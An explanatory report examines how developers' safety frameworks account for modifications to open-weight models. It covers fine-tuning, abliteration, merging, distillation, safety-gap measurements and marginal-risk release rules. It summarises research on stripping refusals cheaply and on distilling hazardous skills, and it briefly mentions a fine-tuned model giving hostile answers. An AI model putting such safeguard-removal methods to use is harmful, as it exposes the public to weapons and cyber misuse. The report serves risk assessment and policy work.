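# How developers' safety frameworks account for what others do to released model weights

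## Open weights and what a safety framework promises

A large language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and let the public use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). Other developers release models with open weights, which means they offer the weights for download so that other people can run and change the model on their own machines.

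Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the description of training data that the definition requires.

There are good reasons to want the file. A hospital or law firm can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and no provider can alter or retire the model underneath it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, add that training a leading model from nothing costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so that poorer institutions can build on such models only if somebody gives the weights away. Open models also tend to be cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind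 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put one long simulated network attack at roughly $85 on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 on the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. (DeepSeek did not get as far into the network.)

### What a developer gives up

When someone uses a hosted model, every request passes through the company's computers. The company can filter requests before they reach the model and filter the answers before they reach the user. It can also keep logs, notice that an account has spent a week asking about the same toxin, and ban it. If a new trick for getting round the filters spreads online, the company can change them for every user at once, and in a serious enough case it can withdraw the model. The filters and monitoring that a company runs around a hosted model are called service-level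 safeguards. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

Someone who downloads the file gets only the built-in safeguards, meaning safe behaviour trained into the weights, such as refusing dangerous requests. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily. The developer also cannot take the file back. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

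How much worse is that, in numbers? Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a way to write it down. For each route to harm they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage one success does. Subtracting the damage that would happen without AI leaves the part that AI adds. They then scale that part by the way the developer releases the model:

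harm under release condition *r* = *s*<sub>*r*</sub> × harm through a public API

A public API has *s* = 1 by definition. Limiting access to vetted users puts *s* below 1, and open weights can push it above 1, because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, strip its safety layers and build it into automated tools. The paper's values for *s* are illustrative guesses. The formula also has a weakness that matters for release decisions, which is that it assumes looser conditions only put the same model in more hands. Someone who fine-tunes a model may also make it better at the harmful task, which raises the chance of success, and a single multiplier cannot separate this effect from wider access.

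### What other people do with the file

A derivative is a model made by changing released weights, such as by fine-tuning or merging them, or by training on the released model's outputs. Most derivatives are harmless.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks. It costs far less than the original training because the model already has general abilities that only have to be adapted. For example, a clinic that wants visit notes in its own format might fine-tune a model on a few thousand old notes.

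Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually with little or no training. In the simplest case it is a kind of averaging. For example, a hobbyist with two derivatives of the same parent model, one that writes good Portuguese and one that writes good code, can try to merge them into a model that does both.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A shop might have a large model answer fifty thousand customer questions, then use the answers to train a model small enough to run on a phone. People can also distil hosted models, but the host can notice the traffic and cut it off.

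Safeguard removal is any change that stops a model from refusing what its developer trained it to refuse. Often it is just fine-tuning with a different aim. Users don't have to make the change themselves. For example, a crime novelist whose model refuses to write a murder scene can download a version that someone else has already altered.

Removing a safeguard from released weights exposes an ability the model already had, whereas fine-tuning on specialist data or merging in a specialist model can add an ability it lacked. A developer who tests thoroughly before release might find the existing ability, but can't find one that is added later.

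### Where open models stand in December 2026

All of this matters more because open models are capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Moonshot had put its weights on Hugging Face about a month earlier (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have had private models at these levels sooner, so the true lag could be longer.

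Chinese developers have led in open models for some time, with Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai, maker of the GLM models) and DeepSeek in front. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated in mid-October that without two new American releases, more than twenty Chinese open models would have beaten the best Western one. One of the two was Meta's Muse Spark Open, then the strongest American open model by a clear margin. It remained the strongest for about six weeks, until Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. In Amazon's own tests on a software-engineering benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and Muse Spark Open scored 56.6 (Amazon, 2026).

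How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends a good deal on what one measures. Two governments tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it about eight months behind the frontier across a range of benchmarks. AISI found that it matched a closed model only five months older on short hacking tasks, but did worse than one seven months older on a long simulated attack. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the research group Epoch AI put the best open model of October, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber ability more broadly. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out later, beats Claude Opus 5.5 at software engineering but gets little more than half the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to any one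 dangerous ability, and a developer who wants to know about that ability has to test for it.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which severe risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a stated level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

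The present frameworks owe most to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises made at the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to them. These included Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Zhipu, the only Chinese company in the first group. Four more companies joined later. In the text of AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to deploy a model only if the remaining risk stays below those thresholds.

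The Seoul commitments mention weights twice, both times in provisions on protecting unreleased ones, and have no clause on weights that a company releases. They could be read as making a developer responsible for what others make of its model, because signatories must consider how well their safeguards reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse", and stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model is among the most foreseeable misuses. But the commitments cover a model or system that the company itself develops and deploys, so a company could argue that someone else's derivative is a different model, which it neither developed nor deployed. The text does not settle the question, so each company has settled or avoided it in its own framework.

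Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, which both release open weights, had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The promise has since begun to become a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

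Most frameworks follow the same steps. The developer first identifies a threat, such as a person with little training using the model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, a description of what the model would have to be able to do for that threat to become serious, and evaluators test the model against it. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a threshold as the point at which a model warrants a closer look and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds those safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. A release threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework forbids release or attaches conditions to it.

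Open weights disrupt this sequence at the safeguard step. Bengio and colleagues give a typical rule, in which the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use such weapons. Those measures all work only if the developer alone has the weights. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include measures to keep outsiders from getting the weights, but an open release lets outsiders get them. Because this removes most of the safeguards, safety depends far more on the test and on the decision to release.

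*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

### Three things a developer can test

A framework that requires a test must also specify what the evaluators are testing, and there are three options for the same model.

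Developers can test the hosted product with its filters and monitoring switched on. If a filter blocks the dangerous answer, the product passes. The result is a fair guide to what a customer of the service could obtain, but it gives almost no information about what someone who downloads the weights could obtain.

Evaluators can test the bare weights without service-level safeguards by switching off the company's outer filters and leaving the model itself unchanged. AISI's cyber evaluations of open models come close to this. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Meta's model card for Muse Spark Open, which Lambert quotes, mentions extra safety training for use "as a standalone model without system guardrails", so Meta had this condition in mind. A good result can still mislead, because the model may be capable of a dangerous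 task but refuse it, and an attacker would train away the refusals first.

Developers can also test the weights after hostile retraining. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, evaluators train the model as an attacker would and then measure its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its "High" threshold. The practice is not yet routine. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a July 2026 statement of research priorities with more than a hundred contributors, still lists pre-release testing for deliberate harmful retraining among the areas that need work. The test also shows only what one team achieved with the data, money and methods it had at the time, whereas others can keep retraining the weights for as long as copies exist.

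The three results can differ widely. A model might block every weapons question as a hosted product, answer a few as bare weights, and answer most after modest retraining. Or the last two results might nearly match, if the developer had kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data and the attacker could not easily put it back. A rule that "the model" must stay below a threshold leaves unclear which result counts. The following discussion examines that gap and whether each developer treats it as its own responsibility or somebody else's.

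## Deciding which modifications to plan for

Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to consider what others might do to them and who could do each thing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu, lists fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, merging, distillation and compression, among others. It sorts potential users into four groups. Ordinary users run whatever they can download and don't change the weights. Skilled developers have one powerful machine and public tools. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

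An open release gives all four groups access to the weights at once, and the groups help each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. But they can download a version from someone who has already removed them, so a planner can't dismiss a modification just because most people couldn't make it.

### How many derivatives there are

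Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The number that descend from any one release is harder to determine. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 derivatives of just four small models, one each from Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. That count includes only derivatives whose tags name the parent, so the real number is probably higher.

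In *The ATOM Report* (2026), Lambert and Brand found that 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen models and 11 per cent from Meta's Llama. They excluded derivatives with five downloads or fewer and copies that only change the file format. Llama's share had stayed at about a tenth even though Meta had released few models in the previous year, so people keep modifying a model long after its developer has moved on. They also modify each other's modified models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes accounted for 7 per cent of downloads.

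A visible minority of uploaders set out to remove safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The international report covers what such people could do, while 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted what they did between January 2024 and March 2026. It found 3,471 models stripped of safeguards, 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges. The two studies used different definitions and dates, so their totals don't show a trend. Llama and Qwen each accounted for roughly three in ten of the repositories in the 10a Labs count. The copies are in other people's accounts and often on other sites, so deleting the original does not remove them.

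### Removing refusals

The early results are famous but now mostly of historical interest. Gomes recounts that Qi and colleagues needed only ten training examples and less than $0.20 to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that the attack also worked on Meta's Llama 2. Lermen and colleagues then removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200. Toh and Jain (2026) cite this experiment in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* as evidence that testing a base model tells us little about its derivatives. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are several generations old, and a developer might hope that safety training has since become harder to remove.

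Abliteration, a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusals, has not reliably become harder with newer models. It requires no further training and only a single graphics processor. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer models from the same families, applying several versions of the edit to each and using an automatic judge to score their answers to 972 harmful requests. The most effective edit for each model reduced the share of requests refused from 89 per cent to under 1 per cent on Google's Gemma 4 31B, from 74 to 4 per cent on Mistral Small 3.2, from 84 to 11 per cent on Olmo 3.1 32B and from 90 to 14 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B.

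After editing, the newer Qwen and Olmo models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors did, but the newer Gemma kept far fewer. These comparisons are uncertain, because repeating the procedure on two small models changed one result by as much as 25 percentage points. Young also set the same limit on the search for every edit, and an attacker could search for longer. Other people had already published edited versions of the same Qwen and Olmo models that refused fewer requests than Young's best attempts, only 1.4 per cent for Qwen and 0.7 per cent for Olmo. Those versions' average scores on tests of ordinary ability were within a point of the original models' scores.

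Young's models had at most 32 billion parameters, while the strongest open models are many times larger. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse, reports that someone has already demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, but adds that the process is uncertain at that scale and often damages the model. Size is also a practical obstacle, since nobody is going to run Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on a home computer. But a company in a permissive country could use targeted removal on such a model and sell access to it, and its customers would need only an account.

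The same article describes a pilot in which the group Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Two were stripped versions, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across all models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals.

Stripping a model also takes less labour than it used to. 10a Labs found that producers made about 89 original stripped models a month before an automated tool appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. It is sensible to plan on a stripped version of any popular model existing soon after release.

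A model stripped of its safeguards is not necessarily good at the tasks it no longer refuses. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 per cent but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Judging the danger therefore requires measuring compliance and ability separately.

### What the refusals were hiding

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this for ten sizes of model. Their toolkit, from the research organisation FAR.AI, removes a model's safeguards in several ways and runs the same tests before and after. They define two quantities:

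effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice benchmark of nearly 4,000 questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are technical rather than openly harmful, and the team counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests, generated by the team, that the model goes along with. A separate test of 100 trivia questions checks whether removal has damaged the model's ordinary answers.

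The team tested Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by direct edits to the weights and by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples. Multiplying their published figures for biology gives the following results for the fine-tuned versions (small mismatches come from rounding):

| Model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | Safety gap |
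|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

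Nearly all of the change comes from increased compliance. Llama 3.1 405B answered 85 per cent of the biology questions correctly before and after the modification, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from 3 to 80 per cent. Meta's safety training had trained the model to withhold its knowledge but had not removed it.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly right, but the cause differs between the two model families. The Llama models refused strongly at almost every size, so their gap grew because larger models knew more. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests as released, and this limited the size of its gap. The smallest Qwen models complied with about three quarters of such requests as released, so they had hardly any safeguards to lose. The Qwen gap grew with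 size largely because larger models refused more, and it stopped growing between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

The capability after removal is therefore the most important column for a release decision. The gap shows how much a test of the safeguarded model would understate that capability. Tests of only the models as released would have made Llama 3.1 405B look about as harmless as the version with 3 billion parameters.

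The numbers are rough, because answering multiple-choice questions requires far less ability than guiding someone through laboratory work, and a model that guessed every answer and refused nothing would still score about 0.25. Fine-tuning also made the Llama models worse at trivia, typically by 10 to 30 points, though the direct edits did not, and the largest models declined least. Removing the biggest model's safeguards took some effort, because the toolkit could not handle the model on eight high-end graphics processors and the team had to build a separate setup. The study covers two model families from 2024, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering, so a developer releasing a model today would have to run the measurement again.

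### Losing safeguards by accident

The same study also tested fine-tuning without harmful intent. The team fine-tuned each model on 50 examples with only safe responses. This weakened the safeguards, even though many of the examples showed the model politely refusing a harmful request. Compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 0 to 74 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 3 to 60 per cent on the 405-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 examples, it reached 86 and 77 per cent, respectively.

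Later work also found that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with models that refused every request in a benchmark of harmful instructions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the models complied with more than 52 per cent of the requests, even though the researchers had picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. *SafeTune* (2026) notes that other teams have found this effect across open model families.

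*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several of researchers' explanations for why further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. One is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that learns to open its answers differently may no longer refuse. Another is that safe behaviour depends on a small share of the parameters, which training on an unrelated task can easily disturb.

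The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. SafeTune's researchers also warn against relying on a single benchmark. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its visit notes has to test its own version, because it can't look up how much safety the model will lose. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't realise they need to run such tests.

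Fine-tuning on a narrow task occasionally changes how a model behaves on unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. This seems much rarer in open models. When Dickson repeated the experiment on nine of them, 0.68 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07 per cent without the fine-tuning.

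Fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's refusals spreads less safe models through ordinary businesses. If a company puts such a model on a public website, a stranger can misuse it without access to the weights. For the gravest risks, these accidents don't increase the maximum harm, since a determined attacker would have removed the refusals anyway.

### Training in a skill the model lacked

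Giving a model a new ability is harder than exposing one it already has, because it requires specialist data, people who can tell good data from bad, and enough computing power to train the model without damaging it. Tse and colleagues argue that for the largest open models this risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because even running such a model takes substantial hardware and expertise.

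Distillation weakens what may look like the strongest protection, the shortage of data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on answers that the safeguards of closed frontier models allowed. On hazardous chemistry, the training closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The gain increased with the amount of data and the ability of the frontier model that supplied it.

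This should worry a developer who judges a model by what its weights contain on release day, because the open model can improve whenever someone else launches a better closed one. Still, 60 per cent of the gap remained. There is also a hint that the hardest skills are hard to copy. In a joint British and American test that CTC West Point describes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the shortfall, but only as a hypothesis.

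A developer has to plan both for people removing a model's refusals and for people training it to be more capable, because planning for only one misses risks from the other. Suppose a model refuses nearly all questions about a dangerous procedure, but could guide a novice through half of it if it didn't refuse. Removing the refusals quickly and easily makes that half available to almost anyone. A team with good data might then train the model to guide a novice through three quarters. A developer who plans only for removal would miss the added quarter, while one who thinks only of expert attackers might conclude that the danger is remote and overlook the half already available to almost anyone.

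The two changes can also easily happen together. If 50 harmless examples can break a model's refusals, a team that trains it on specialist data will probably break them too, even without trying to. So it makes little sense to estimate the added skill on a model that still refuses. OpenAI tried to measure the combined result before releasing gpt-oss by adversarially fine-tuning the model.

### Merging

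Ordinary merges seem to do little damage. In a control experiment, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairings of five models, each fine-tuned for a different task. The merged models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard set.

Merging models can weaken safeguards if one of the models has few. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their own base models, the versions not yet trained to follow instructions and behave safely. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the share of the base model rose. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly moved, with Qwen staying between 60 and 62 per cent. The researchers argue that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and is at least as unsafe. That argument works for those two models, but it doesn't apply if a developer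 publishes only the safety-trained version or is worried about a merge with somebody else's model.

Merging can even make a fine-tuned model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found that merging fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the safer models they started from made harmful answers less common in most categories.

These experiments merged harmless specialists with one another, or a model with an earlier version of itself. Planners should worry about merges with a model that someone has trained for a dangerous task or stripped of its safeguards. 10a Labs reports that people merge stripped models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. No experiment here measures how much dangerous skill carries over. Until one does, a cautious planner would treat merging as an easy way to pass on a dangerous skill without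 repeating the training that produced it.

### Tools and agent software

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Someone can connect it to a search engine or a library of technical papers, or wrap it in agent software that lets it run programs and work through a long task. Tse and colleagues point out that leaving hazardous material out of the training data limits the knowledge a model has, but not what it can do with a document a user gives it. Toh and Jain propose a five-level scale of autonomy, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources and create further agents. The same downloaded weights could fall at either end of this scale, depending on the software around them.

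These are arguments rather than measurements, but people are building the software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in stripped models and coincided with those models becoming easier to install.

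Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests when a model's use of tools changes. Developers can do this before release, but afterwards other people write the tools, and better agent software can make a model more capable than it was when the developer tested it a year earlier. Testing a model with the best tools available is therefore a more accurate guide to what it could do after release than testing it alone, but the results still need some allowance for tools that don't exist yet.

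### Closed models with fine-tuning access

One objection is that much of this also applies to closed models. Many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and the cheapest of the early attacks, by Qi and colleagues, used such a service. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported that fine-tuning had removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, as well as the open DeepSeek-R1, despite the companies' moderation systems. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights addresses one route to the problem but not the underlying weakness.

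The objection is right that refusals are fragile, and it implies that a closed developer who sells fine-tuning should test what customers could turn the model into. It is much weaker on what happens once someone attacks the model. Toh and Jain note that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke access. The provider may fail to notice, as the FAR.AI results suggest, but even then the attacker has no model file to share. With published weights, the first person to succeed can share the modified model with everyone else. Customers of a hosted model also can't make direct edits such as abliteration.

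Gomes also identifies a gap in European law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant. The person who removes them may therefore have no duties under those rules, so it matters more whether the original developer planned for a version without refusals.

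## Choosing what the release threshold is measured against

After a developer removes its model's safeguards and retrains it to see how dangerous others could make it, the developer has to decide what to compare the result with. Two developers with identical test results can make opposite decisions if one asks whether the model is dangerous and the other asks whether it is more dangerous than models people can already download.

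### Four decision rules

A developer can compare the model as shipped with a fixed danger level. This tests the developer's own product in the form most people will run. It also fits a common view that whoever strips out the safeguards is responsible for the result. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, warn that making developers legally liable for what derivatives produce would harm open developers, since users can modify a model to generate illegal content. But a developer can refuse liability for a stripped version and still consider that version before publishing the weights. The comparison is a weak safety test. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would count refusals that mostly disappeared after fine-tuning as evidence of safety.

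A stricter rule compares the modified model with the same fixed level. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most capable version that a well-resourced actor could produce by fine-tuning the weights, because the developer can't choose which version an attacker will use. The result depends on how much effort the testers put into fine-tuning. Developers following this rule can also end up withholding a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already been widely downloaded.

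The marginal-risk rule is meant to avoid that. It compares the modified model with the best open model already available and counts only the difference. The main reason for looking at marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is to keep restrictions in proportion to the risk a release adds. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They consider a difference in risk easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence on them is thin.

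Finally, a developer can set a red line at the level of risk it considers unacceptable and require the estimated risk of a release to fall below that line by a safety margin. The margin is there because attackers may do better than the testers did, and because nobody can recall the weights if the estimate is wrong. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that a threshold stated as a level of risk measures the right thing directly but is hard to apply reliably, because future risk is so uncertain. That uncertainty is also the best argument for a margin. However, a margin keeps some useful models unpublished that would have done no harm, and there is no agreed way to decide how wide it should be.

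### One model under all four rules

In a hypothetical example, evaluators score dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and the developer treats 70 as the danger level. The developer's model scores 10 as shipped, 45 with its refusals removed, and 58 after hostile fine-tuning. The best competing open-weight model scores 55 before such fine-tuning and 61 after it.

| Rule | Release if | Comparison | Result |
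|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped model, fixed level | score < 70 | 10 and 70 | Release |
| Modified model, fixed level | score < 70 | 58 and 70 | Release |
| Marginal risk, rival untuned | score ≤ rival's score | 58 and 55 | Withhold |
| Marginal risk, rival tuned | score ≤ rival's score | 58 and 61 | Release |
| Red line with 15-point margin | score ≤ 70 − 15 | 58 and 55 | Withhold |

The model passes a fixed threshold of 70 with 60 points to spare as shipped, but only 12 after hostile fine-tuning.

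The result of a marginal test depends on whether the developer tuned the rival model. The developer's model is 3 points ahead of the untuned rival, so a rule that allows no increase forbids release, but it is 3 points behind the tuned rival, so the same rule permits release. Comparing tuned with tuned is fairer, since somebody who can retrain one open model can usually retrain another. It is also more work, because the developer has to tune a competitor's model as thoroughly as its own. A developer who tunes the rival more thoroughly than its own model will make its release look safer than it is. Many marginal tests also tolerate a small increase, and with an allowance of 5 points the model would pass either way.

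The 15-point margin lowers the limit to 55, and the model fails by 3 points. (It is a coincidence that the untuned rival also scores 55.) If the testers had only removed the refusals, they would have recorded 45 and the model would have passed, so a margin of this size does not make up for a weak test. The example also treats an ability score as an estimate of risk. A real estimate would have to include how many people are likely to try and how much damage a success would do.

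### Where the marginal-risk argument came from

People were making the argument before it had a name. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* complained that people often dismissed this worry by saying GPT-2 was not much better than existing models. It argued that GPT-2 was substantially better at writing long passages, but that the exact size of the improvement was not central to the case for withholding it.

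A year later, Shevlane and Dafoe put the idea in general terms in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that the effect of publishing AI research depends on "counterfactual possession", meaning how much of the research both attackers and defenders would have learned without the publication. If attackers would have had the knowledge anyway and defenders wouldn't, publishing helps.

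EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, used a blunter version of this argument to defend building an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Its *Why release a large language model* argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded organisations were already copying the model, and OpenAI had estimated its lead at about six months at best. But EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

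The phrase "marginal risk" reached policy debates through Bommasani and colleagues in December 2023. They called it the critical question about open models, and asked how much risk these add compared with closed models or with older technology such as search engines. Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure with six steps:

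1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its procedure for assessing marginal risk to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The paper also applied the procedure to two threats. It judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. It judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because a fine-tuned image model lets someone with no skill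 do what used to take practice with Photoshop. The judgment about security flaws dates from early 2024. Open models can now carry out much of a simulated network attack on their own, so a developer would have to redo that analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the procedure as a complete way to decide on a release. It has no method for weighing risks against benefits, and it can't account for unforeseen dangers.

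The early papers mostly examined what open models add to a world of closed models and search engines, but safety frameworks then changed the comparison. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six developers' frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes frameworks as especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk and is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". "Existing tools" could mean libraries and search engines, or it could include the strongest recent open model.

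Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. They find partial precedents in transport and biosecurity. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, and biosecurity experts sometimes accept that one more laboratory adds little risk if many already study the same virus. But transport regulators compare new systems with the safest available rather than the most dangerous, and virus laboratories work under strict oversight that AI developers don't have.

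### How small steps add up

A baseline that includes other companies' latest releases moves every time somebody publishes a model. On the same invented scale, the best available open model scores 55 and a marginal test allows an increase of up to 5 points. A developer releases a model that scores 59, which passes because it adds 4 points, and 59 becomes the new baseline. The next three releases score 63, 67 and 71. Each adds 4 points and passes, so the last one exceeds the danger level of 70 without any developer having broken its rule.

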